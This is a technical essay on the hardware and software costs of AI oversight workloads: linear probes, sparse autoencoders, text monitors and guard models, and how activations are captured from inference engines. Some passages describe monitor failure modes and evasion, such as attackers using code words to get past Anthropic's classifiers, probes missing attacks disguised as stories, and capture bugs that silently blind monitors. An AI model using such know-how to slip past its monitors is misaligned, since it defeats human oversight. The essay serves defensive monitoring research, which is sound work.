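# Should AI Chip Design and Compute Governance Account for Oversight Workloads?

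## Oversight workloads and the chips they run on

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies buy these chips to train models and serve users, but some of the computing goes into oversight workloads, the computing done to understand, monitor or audit an AI model. Examples include scanning a model's internal numbers for signs of harmful intent, having a second model read its answers, and keeping records that an investigator can open later. Oversight workloads use the same memory, links and arithmetic as everything else in the data centre. One question is therefore whether the design of chips and clouds makes oversight harder or easier. Another is whether proposals to govern AI through its hardware, which have so far centred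 on where the chips are and how much computing they do, could also require the hardware to support oversight.

Compute governance means monitoring or regulating AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do, and says that outsiders cannot yet use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to verify those workings reliably. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function built into or attached to AI hardware that reports on or limits the hardware's use. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a data centre holds no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a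 forbidden one, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The check therefore has to happen while the computation runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that HEMs could report how much compute a job used, on what data and with which training techniques. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts 20 mechanisms and sorts them into monitoring (detecting what a chip is doing), verification (proving that a claim of compliance is true) and enforcement (constraining or penalising violations).

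### When oversight runs

Some oversight happens while the model is answering a user. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that uses some of the model's activations to predict a property such as harmful intent. Activations are the many intermediate numbers a model computes for each token (a word or a piece of one). The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises a flag if w·x + b passes a threshold. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes became safety monitors. Companies now run them in production to catch misuse. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) says probes are attractive because they reuse activations the model computes anyway.

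*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running probes on live traffic, distinguishes two ways to attach a probe. An inline probe runs in the generation path and can stop a request before the next token appears, or very soon after. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and never delays the answer, but by default it loses data if it falls behind. In both cases the signal is available while the model is still processing the prompt, so a probe can raise an alarm before the model generates any harmful text.

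The other live tool is the text monitor, a second model that reads the first model's prompts, reasoning or outputs and flags problems. It needs no access to the first model's internals, so it works even when the user can reach that model only over the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring inputs, outputs, chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and internal cognition. Text monitors can cover the first three, and probes are used for internal cognition. The distinction matters because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

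Audits and incident reviews happen after the fact, so keeping records matters much more than speed. To find out why a model did something, an investigator needs the transcript, the exact version of the model, and perhaps the activations.

Offline work has no particular conversation to protect. The main example is training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of a very large number, which people can often label ("legal language", say, or "the user is upset"). In its basic form an SAE computes

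f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), and then x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where f has many more entries than x, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising the size of the entries in f, so that most of them end up at zero. Circuit tracing goes a step further and works out which features in early layers of the model drive which features in later ones, and through them the answer. Both need activations from a large number of inputs. The boundary with live work is porous, since a finished SAE can also feed a probe on live traffic.

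### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator is built around arithmetic units that multiply blocks of numbers together. NVIDIA calls them Tensor Cores, and its newest GPU has 896 of them, according to *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026). The on-chip memory right beside them is extremely fast but small. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), further out in the same package, consists of stacks of memory dies that hold the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its working data. Links outside the package connect the accelerator to other accelerators, because the largest models do not fit on one chip, and to the host, an ordinary processor with its own memory, disks and network connection.

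| | NVIDIA Rubin | Google TPU7x (Ironwood) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 4,000 | 2,307 |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 192 GiB |
| HBM bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s |
| Links to other accelerators | 3 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Link to the host | NVLink-C2C, 1.8 TB/s; PCIe, 0.26 TB/s | PCIe |

The Rubin figures for arithmetic, HBM and accelerator links come from NVIDIA's product page; its technical article gives somewhat higher peaks of 22 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for the links. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. On both chips, each step away from the arithmetic units offers more storage but less speed. On Rubin, data leaving over PCIe, the standard connection to a host, moves about 75 times more slowly than data moving between HBM and the chip. Moving data farther also takes more energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large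 Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts one fetch from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation.

### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, makes a convenient example. For each incoming token, the model looks up a vector of 8,192 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

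x ← x + attention(x), and then x ← x + feed-forward(x).

In the attention step, the layer multiplies x by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query with the key of each token so far to get a score for that token. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. Each layer runs 64 of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward step then works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one.

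Attention scores are the shortest-lived of these numbers. A prompt of 4,096 tokens gives each head a matrix of about 17 million scores, and over all heads and layers that would come to about 170 GB in 16-bit numbers, more than the model's weights. So engineers write attention programs that never store the full matrix. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes how such a program works through the scores in small tiles and avoids writing large intermediate results to main memory. Each tile stays in on-chip memory only briefly before the next one replaces it. A researcher who wants to see where a model was attending has to change that program or compute the scores again.

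The residual stream lasts a little longer. One token's vector takes up 16 KB and has to stay available from one layer to the next. Typically one GPU program, or kernel, writes activations to memory and the next kernel reads them, after which the space can be reused. In vLLM, a widely used inference engine (the program that schedules requests and runs the model on accelerators), Khatri found that Llama-type layers output two vectors and leave the next layer to add them. A tool that copies only the first gets the output of the feed-forward step, which is the wrong input for a probe trained on the residual stream. vLLM adds the vectors with a fused kernel, which merges several steps and overwrites both vectors in place, so Undercurrent has to compute its own sum before that happens. This design makes serving faster, but the chip doesn't require it, and a different engine could work differently.

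Keys and values stay the longest. Every later token needs them, so the engine keeps them in the KV cache for as long as the request runs. Patel and Singh give its size, in 16-bit numbers, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes.

Llama 3 70B shares its keys and values among groups of heads, so it has only 8 key-value heads of size 128. Its key-value cache takes about 330 KB per token, or 1.3 GB for 4,096 tokens and 43 GB for 128,000. Older designs without this sharing need far more. Because the model computes keys and values from the residual stream, the cache is also a partial, compressed record of the model's internal state, but the original vectors can't simply be read back from it.

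### The roofline rule

An accelerator can run short of arithmetic, or of data to do arithmetic on. The roofline rule puts this in one line:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte, is the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the crossover point, which Berkeley Lab's introductory slides call the machine balance. Below that point, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time. The crossover point is about 208 operations per byte for Rubin at 16-bit precision (4,000 ÷ 19.2) and about 313 for Ironwood.

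Most of a transformer's work is multiplying activations by weights. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, calculates the intensity of this multiplication, or the number of operations per byte moved. Multiplying B tokens, each a vector of length D, by a D × F weight matrix takes 2BDF operations and moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes at 16-bit precision. When B is small relative to D and F, the weights account for most of the bytes moved, so the intensity is roughly B, the number of tokens processed each time the weights are loaded from memory.

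Serving a model has two phases, one limited mainly by arithmetic and the other by memory bandwidth. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, Llama 3 70B needs about two operations per weight per token. All of that arithmetic would take a Rubin running at its peak about 143 milliseconds, while reading the 140 GB of weights would take about 7, so arithmetic is the limit by a wide margin. (Both figures ignore the attention scores.) A very short prompt would be limited by memory bandwidth instead, which is presumably why *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls prefill only "often" compute bound.

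Decode, the second phase, writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Now a single token has to pay for the whole trip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) writes the fastest possible step as

t = (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth.

For one short conversation with Llama 3 70B on Rubin, this gives a minimum of 7.3 milliseconds per step, or at most 137 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes about 0.035 milliseconds of that time. A 128,000-token context raises the minimum to 9.5 milliseconds. Real steps take longer.

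Serving many users together helps, since one pass over the weights then produces a token for each of them. But each conversation has its own cache, and the chip has to read every cache at every step, so a larger batch does not raise the arithmetic intensity of attention. Memory also limits the batch size. To reach 208 tokens per step, a single Rubin would have to hold 208 conversations, and at 4,096 tokens each their caches alone would need 279 GB. With the 140 GB of weights also in memory, the chip can hold only about 110 conversations. Lower precision does not make decode compute-bound either. Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each weight shrinks only by half, so the crossover rises to around 456 tokens.

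Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. In January 2026 they wrote that no GPU or TPU was designed solely for language-model inference. Google has since split its TPU line into training and inference chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports. Operators also often run prefill and decode on different servers, so a probe that follows a whole conversation has to run on both.

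The same rule applies to oversight workloads, which differ in the hardware resources they need most. A linear probe is a dot product, which performs about half an operation for each byte it loads, so nearly all of its work is moving the activation vector to wherever the probe runs. A text monitor that reads a long transcript and returns a one-word verdict is almost pure prefill. It needs arithmetic capacity, which decode leaves idle, but it also needs HBM space for its own weights and cache, which decode does not leave free. Training an SAE on large batches also relies mainly on arithmetic, provided the activations arrive fast enough.

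## What probes, feature readers and text monitors cost to run

At two operations per weight, a dense model (one that uses all of its weights on every token) with N weights performs about 2N operations per token, again leaving out the attention scores. The same count works for monitors. If d is the length of the residual-stream vector, then

- a linear probe on one layer needs 2d operations per token;
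- an SAE encoder (the half of the network that turns activations into features) with m features needs 2md per layer;
- a text monitor with N_m weights needs 2N_m.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, has 405 billion weights and 126 layers, and represents each token as a vector of 16,384 numbers. It performs about 810 billion operations per token, and its weights take up 810 GB at 16-bit precision. Monitors running beside it would need the following computing resources:

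| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the model's arithmetic | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 33 thousand | 0.000004% | 33 KB |
| Linear probe, all 126 layers | 4.1 million | 0.0005% | 4.1 MB |
| SAE encoder, 1 million features, one layer | 33 billion | 4% | 33 GB |
| SAE encoders, 1 million features, every layer | 4.1 trillion | 510% | 4.1 TB |
| Text monitor, 8 billion weights | 16 billion | 2% | 16 GB |
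| Text monitor, 70 billion weights | 140 billion | 17% | 140 GB |

A linear probe is close to free. Even a thousand of them, each reading all 126 layers, would add only half a percent to the arithmetic, as long as they run on the chips where the activations already are. (Copying activations to the host is a separate expense.)

An SAE with a million features at one layer has 16.4 billion encoder weights, so its encoder takes as much compute to run as a text monitor of that size. An operator might well accept 4% more arithmetic for one layer. But SAEs at every layer would need five times the model's own arithmetic, and their weights alone would take up 15 Rubin chips, while the model fits on three.

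Often a monitor needs only a few features, and reading those can take far less compute than running the whole SAE. Each feature has its own row of d encoder weights, so reading one feature takes the same compute as running one linear probe. Whether software can skip the other features depends on the type of SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two common types. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold, so a program can compute only the features it needs. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest features, so a program has to compute every feature to find them.

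An SAE adds proportionally more arithmetic to a mixture-of-experts model, because the model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, though it must still keep all of them in memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token, and its vectors have 2,048 numbers. A million-feature SAE at one layer would add 68% to its arithmetic but only 7% to its weights. A million features is a lot for such a small model, but the example shows that the 4% figure for Llama doesn't hold for all models.

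### A thousand monitors on one server

Operators may want to watch for many things at once. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, tested a server running 1,000 monitors beside one model. Their own monitor, GateWatch, is a small logical rule over SAE features. It turns each feature into yes-or-no facts about a conversation: whether the feature fired on the last token, whether it fired anywhere, and whether it fired at least twice. The software that builds the rules keeps the facts that best separate positive from negative training examples and joins a few of them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. One rule distinguishes HR support tickets from IT tickets with a single OR of two features.

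Spanioli and David tested the method on 24 classification tasks, such as spam, sentiment, grammar and paraphrase, using Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers. Rules of up to five gates used 3.8 features on average and classified 80.5% of the test cases correctly. A probe on all 16,384 features of an SAE got 81.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The best probes trained directly on activations got 83.8%, and plain logistic regression, which is a linear probe, did about as well. Using the SAE therefore made the features readable but did not improve accuracy. Each GateWatch rule took 26 KiB of memory, compared with 113 KiB for logistic regression and 113 MiB for the SAE probe.

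That comparison favours GateWatch, which used every layer and every token, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. Under the same restriction, its accuracy fell to 74.0%, 7.64 points behind the SAE probe. Results also varied by task. The rules beat the SAE probe by 2.6 points on tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks where the answer depends on how sentences relate to each other, which are probably closer to detecting deception.

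For the serving test, Spanioli and David installed 1,000 probes of each type in vLLM. Each cell shows the percentage of normal throughput that the server kept, followed by the percentage of KV-cache space it kept.

| Probe type | Layer 20, last token | 42 layers, last token | 42 layers, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, buffered | 98.5 / 99.9 | 92.3 / 94.8 | 85.1 / 76.5 |
| Linear, streamed | 98.1 / 99.9 | 95.2 / 99.4 | 95.8 / 99.3 |
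| Small neural network | 96.8 / 99.7 | 84.9 / 86.8 | 81.3 / 68.5 |
| SAE, full encoder | 95.8 / 98.7 | 80.3 / 82.8 | did not fit |
| SAE, needed features only | 95.8 / 98.7 | 84.8 / 90.3 | 66.1 / 72.2 |
| GateWatch | 97.6 / 99.9 | 97.5 / 99.8 | 97.1 / 99.8 |

Every type of probe adds little overhead when it reads one layer and one token, but the types differ more when they read the whole model. An SAE probe over all layers and tokens cut the server's throughput by a third, and under live traffic of 8 requests per second it nearly doubled the time that the slowest 1% of tokens took. GateWatch increased that time by 5.5%.

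The most useful comparison is between the two linear rows, which use the same probes. The buffered version stores activations from every layer and applies the probes at the end. The streamed version applies each probe as its layer runs and keeps only a running score. Both give the same result because a linear probe's score for an average vector equals the average of its scores for the individual vectors. Streaming cut the data that the server carries for each request from 588 KiB to 3.9 KiB and recovered nearly all of the lost cache space on the same chip. A neural-network probe can't be streamed this way because it applies a nonlinear step to the averaged vector. GateWatch is still slightly ahead of streamed linear probes, but for anyone concerned only with cost, better software provides most of the benefit.

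All of this ran on a single A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020 with 80 GB of memory. Spanioli and David had trained baseline probes only for layer 20, so they used random weights of the right shape at other layers. Most of the 1,000 GateWatch rules were also synthetic. That shouldn't much affect the compute measurements, because a chip does the same work whatever the weights are, but it does mean nobody has shown 1,000 such monitors detecting anything. The accuracy tests also used fixed benchmark texts rather than traffic from live AI agents.

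### Probes compared with guard models

A guard model is a text monitor that screens each prompt before the main model answers it. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared three guard models with three probes, all protecting Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The simplest probe pools the activations from all tokens and layers into one vector and classifies it. The scoring probe learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the attention probe is a small attention network with about 35 million parameters.

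| Set-up | Time per prompt (ms) | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B alone | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| with pooling probe | 29.7 | 6.5 |
| with scoring probe | 30.9 | 6.7 |
| with attention probe | 40.3 | 7.0 |
| with ToxicChat-T5 (0.78 billion weights) | 88.3 | 8.0 |
| with WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 | 21.1 |
| with Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 | 22.8 |

The memory column follows the formula, with WildGuard and Llama Guard adding about two bytes for each of their weights, but the time column doesn't. A pooling probe with some 3,000 weights adds 12% to the time, and ToxicChat-T5, which is a quarter of the size of the main model, more than triples it. The amount of arithmetic can't explain either increase. Meyoyan and Del Corro ran one prompt at a time, with at most 512 tokens each, and at that scale the fixed time needed to start many small GPU programs probably exceeds the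 time spent on arithmetic.

Their set-up also makes guard models look slower than they would in ordinary use. The main model wrote only one token per prompt, so the guard's extra 60 to 100 milliseconds made up most of the total time. The same delay would be a small part of the wait for an answer of several hundred tokens. An operator could also run the guard at the same time as the main model instead of before it. Two of the guards were more than twice the size of the model they protected. An 8-billion-weight guard adds 2% to the arithmetic when it protects Llama 405B, but it needs 16 GB of memory whatever the size of the main model.

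The attention probe performed about as well as the guard models. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it reached an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 84.5, against 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5. On WildGuardMix, a larger safety benchmark, it scored 88.6, against 88.9 for WildGuard. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probe on WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat, it scored only 72.9, and WildGuard only 70.8. They warn that a probe may fail silently on kinds of harm absent from its training data, and that a guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

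### Production systems at Google and Anthropic

Google has put probes into its Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The paper rates each monitor by a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, the selected probe 2.64%, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.71%.

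The selected probe does worse on some attacks than its average results suggest. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of the attacks and Flash missed 21%. In another test, with attacks inside very long prompts, a basic linear probe missed 99% because it averages over all the tokens, and a few harmful ones barely change the average. The selected probe, which takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%. This change adds almost no overhead at run time. Another design, which weighs tokens by attention, doesn't need a growing cache of its own because the researchers found a way to update its score token by token.

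Google's researchers got their best results from a cascade, in which the probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. One setting of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

Training was the large expense. Some prompts ran to a million tokens, and with vectors the size of Llama 405B's, a single prompt of that length produces 33 GB of activations at one layer. The activations from all the prompts did not fit in the TPUs' high-bandwidth memory, so software had to keep swapping data in from the host, and training cost 22 times as much as it did on short prompts. A custom data-loading pipeline increased accelerator utilization about fivefold. The researchers also found that long prompts were mostly unnecessary. A probe design trained only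 on short prompts had an error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the one trained on long prompts.

Anthropic started with text monitors and added probes later. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one model to screen prompts and another to screen answers as they streamed out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Attackers got past it by having the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a monitor that saw only the answer. The team then switched to one larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities but raised the cost by half.

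A cascade of two text classifiers reduced compute further. The first, a third the size of the second, reads all the traffic and passes on about 10% of it. The first classifier still accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, because running it on all the traffic takes more compute than running the larger one on a tenth. Replacing it with a linear probe on all of the served model's layers removes nearly all of that 77%. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision uses a roughly equal mix of the two scores.

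In December 2025, Anthropic tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its decisions, which is called a shadow deployment. The system flagged 0.05% of queries and used 3.5% as much computing as the older two-model design. If the older design still used computing equal to 23% of serving, the new one would use about 0.8%, but this is a rough estimate because the served model has since changed. Part of the saving came from a newer base model and better serving software rather than from probes. Those two changes alone cut the large classifier's computing to a third.

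The system that needed less compute was also the hardest to break. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. In a separate test on about 7,000 attack conversations, the probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because a probe and a text classifier make less similar mistakes than two text classifiers do.

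SAE-based monitors have reached production too. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes SAE probes that look for personal data in the traffic of AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire found that the probes were far cheaper than using a language model as a judge, with comparable accuracy, and that they generalized from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. This is the supplier's own account, and it seems to conflict with the GateWatch experiment, where linear probes on raw activations beat the SAE probe. The two results may be compatible, since GateWatch did not test generalization from synthetic to real data.

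### Training the feature readers

An SAE has to be trained before anyone can read its features. The largest published collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 to a million features each at three places in every layer. They also trained transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate what a feed-forward step computes. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights. Google DeepMind (2024) also gave a compute figure for the first Gemma Scope, which used about 15% of the compute it took to train Gemma 2 9B and stored 20 pebibytes (about 22 petabytes) of activations.

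The 15% went to a very large set of SAEs on fairly small models. Suppose instead that a developer trained one SAE with a million features for each of Llama 405B's 126 layers, on 4 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, which covers the forward and backward passes, this would take about 10²³ operations. Training the model itself took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the SAEs would add roughly 0.3%. Storing the activations would take 16.5 petabytes, but the developer could avoid this by running the model again whenever it needed them. Google's probe team kept activations on disk because its probes read one layer, while Anthropic's generated them during training because its probes read every layer.

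Circuit tracing takes even more compute and memory. One tool for it, the cross-layer transcoder, reads several layers together and has weights for every pair of layers. McDougall and colleagues explain that the number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the arithmetic in a simple implementation. They reduced the arithmetic to roughly linear growth with GPU programs that skip inactive features, but the weights still grew with the square, so they had to split them across many devices. For Llama 405B, even a modest 16,000 features per layer would require 2.1 trillion weights, or 4.2 TB, if each feature connects to its own layer and every later one. Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. For the larger ones, it trained a different multi-layer network that covers just four layers.

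### Where memory runs out first

A server with four Rubin chips has 1,152 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Llama 405B takes 810 GB, leaving 342 GB, enough for the KV caches of about 160 conversations of 4,096 tokens each. A million-feature SAE at a single layer adds only 4% to the arithmetic, but it uses 33 GB, which displaces 15 of those conversations, or about a tenth. On three chips, the model leaves only 54 GB free, and the SAE would take more than half of that. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the size of both the model and the SAE, but if the operator then moves to two chips, the SAE again takes about a tenth of the memory left for conversations.

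Linear probes don't have this problem. A thousand of them on every layer of Llama 405B would need about 4 GB. The GateWatch test suggests that buffering, which is a software choice, can waste far more memory than the probes occupy. Small neural networks fall in between. Spanioli and David ran a thousand of them across all layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 4.8 GB of weights in total. A thousand networks of the same width would need about 66 GB on Llama 405B.

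Text monitors need plenty of memory, but it doesn't have to be next to the model. Text is small, so an operator can run the monitor on other chips and share it among many servers. A cascade saves memory as well as arithmetic. When only 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, one copy of the monitor can cover about 18 times as much traffic as if it read everything. Such a monitor still depends mainly on arithmetic, but one that reads answers as they stream must also keep its own KV cache for every open conversation.

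An SAE is much harder to move to other hardware because its input is 33 KB per token for each layer it reads, while the token's text is a few bytes. Either the SAE shares the model's memory, or the activations have to be sent to it.

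## Moving activations off the chip

When activations are sent off the chip, software usually limits the transfer before link speed does. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that saved about 3 TB of data, most of it residual-stream vectors, while open models wrote their answers. The runs took several weeks to months, with three NVIDIA H100 GPUs handling the larger models, and saving the vectors slowed generation substantially. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the speed of an H100's PCIe link as 64 GB/s in each direction, which is fast enough to move 3 TB over a single link in about 47 seconds.

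### Why activations are hard to read

A researcher can read an activation on their own machine with a few lines of code. PyTorch, the framework behind most open models, lets a user attach a hook to any layer. A hook is a Python function that runs when the layer finishes and receives its output. But inference engines get much of their speed from techniques that interfere with hooks.

Fused attention kernels, for example, process attention scores in small tiles and discard them, so a hook finds no scores to read. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies such a kernel to save only the scores above a threshold τ. The kernel keeps a running total as it works through the tokens. Each token's share of that total can only shrink as the total grows, so the kernel can safely drop any score whose share is already below τ. The final shares sum to one, so at most 1/τ of them can survive.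 With a threshold of 0.01, each head keeps at most 100 scores for each new token, so the number of saved scores grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, saving scores this way cut throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing them separately cut it by 19.9%.

vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, saves the queries and keys and recomputes the attention scores afterwards. One of the examples that Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe is a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The detector needs only 41 heads of an IBM model, and only the last token's query.

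Compiled graphs are a more serious obstacle. To produce one token, the host normally starts a long series of small GPU programs, and in decode each finishes so quickly that starting them takes up much of the time. Engines therefore record the whole series once, as a CUDA graph (CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform), and replay it with a single command. According to *DeltaServe* (2026), engines can often record all of decode this way, but only parts of prefill, because prompts vary in length. No Python code runs during a replay, so a Python hook never runs. The probe receives nothing, and the server reports no error.

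Other capture mistakes are just as hard to notice. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to check an engine's stored attention data for corruption. One probe overwrote its own results from layer to layer, another read memory that nothing had written to, and a third monitored a path that the model never used. All three experiments finished normally and gave plausible but wrong numbers.

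An operator can turn CUDA graphs off, but this slows generation. Blum and colleagues tested NNsight and TransformerLens, two research tools that run without graphs. Changing the activations at one layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. Their own system, OrigaMI, puts the same operation inside the graph as a GPU program and increased the time by only 1.2%.

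Continuous batching makes it harder to track which activations belong to which request. At each step, the engine joins tokens from many users into one tensor (a block of numbers) with a row for each token. For example, if the engine has already processed 1,024 tokens of Alice's long prompt, the next step might contain 512 more of her tokens and one new token each for Bob and Carol. Rows 0 to 511 are then Alice's tokens 1,024 to 1,535, row 512 is Bob's, and row 513 is Carol's. At the following step, Alice's prompt may be finished and another user's tokens may occupy her rows. Khatri's library, Undercurrent, therefore rebuilds the mapping at every step from the engine's schedule. It goes through the requests in order and calculates each token's position by adding the number of tokens already processed for that request to the row's offset within the request's block. The library raises an error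 if a row belongs to a request it has no record of.

Mistakes in tracking which request a probe's evidence belongs to can let harmful answers through. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that keeps each probe's evidence with the right request and releases text only after the required checks have run. When the researchers removed the parts that tie evidence to requests and clear it for new ones, the server released 878 responses to harmful prompts that the same policy had otherwise refused. Caching causes a related problem when two prompts begin with the same text. The engine reuses the keys and values from the first prompt and does not recompute the shared tokens' activations, so they can't be captured for the second. LMSM avoids this by reading activations at the last token of the prompt, which vLLM always computes.

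Large models are also split across chips. Under tensor parallelism, the usual method within a server, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each result. The chips then add their parts together in a step called an all-reduce, which gives every chip the same residual stream. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in published in a UK government code repository, reads the residual stream after this step, when it is complete, and from only one chip, to avoid duplicates. It works on models of up to a trillion weights spread over several servers. In a test on a single GPU, capturing one layer's activations made vLLM about 20% slower.

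In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) captured activations from every layer of Llama 3.1 70B on four workstation GPUs. Each kind of activation took up 1.97 GB for 1,500 tokens. On the 8B version, their method was 33 to 42 times as fast as an older tool that ran the model again for each layer. They report about 20 tokens per second for the 70B model, but the throughput figures need confirmation because one caption still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, capturing three kinds of activation would produce less than 1 GB/s.

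### How much data there is

The residual stream produces

layers × width × 2 bytes

per token at 16-bit precision. For Llama 405B, this is 126 × 16,384 × 2, or 4.1 MB. Attention scores also grow with the length of the conversation:

layers × heads × tokens so far × 2 bytes.

With 128 heads and 8,000 tokens of context, each new token produces 258 MB of scores. A prompt of 8,000 tokens would produce about a terabyte in total, since earlier tokens attend to less context. The queries and keys needed to recompute those scores are much smaller.

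| Data captured from Llama 405B | Per token | At 10,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 33 KB | 0.33 GB/s |
| Residual stream, all layers | 4.1 MB | 41 GB/s |
| Queries and keys, all layers | 4.4 MB | 44 GB/s |
| Attention scores, all layers, 8,000 tokens of context | 258 MB | 2,580 GB/s |

Rubin's links to the host carry 0.26 TB/s over PCIe and 1.8 TB/s over NVLink-C2C. Makers usually count both directions together, so about 130 GB/s and 900 GB/s, respectively, are available for sending data out.

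PCIe has enough bandwidth to export the full residual stream. Under tensor parallelism, each of the three Rubins that hold Llama 405B has its own copy of the stream, so each could export it for a third of the layers. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is about 14 GB/s per chip, or 11% of PCIe's capacity. Exporting attention scores would take 860 GB/s per chip, which is more than six times PCIe's capacity and nearly all of NVLink-C2C's.

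The arithmetic rate of the chip also puts a ceiling on how fast it can produce residual-stream data. A dense transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights (for Llama 405B, this is almost exact) and performs two operations per weight per token. Dividing by the size of the residual stream gives

operations per byte of residual stream ≈ 12 × width.

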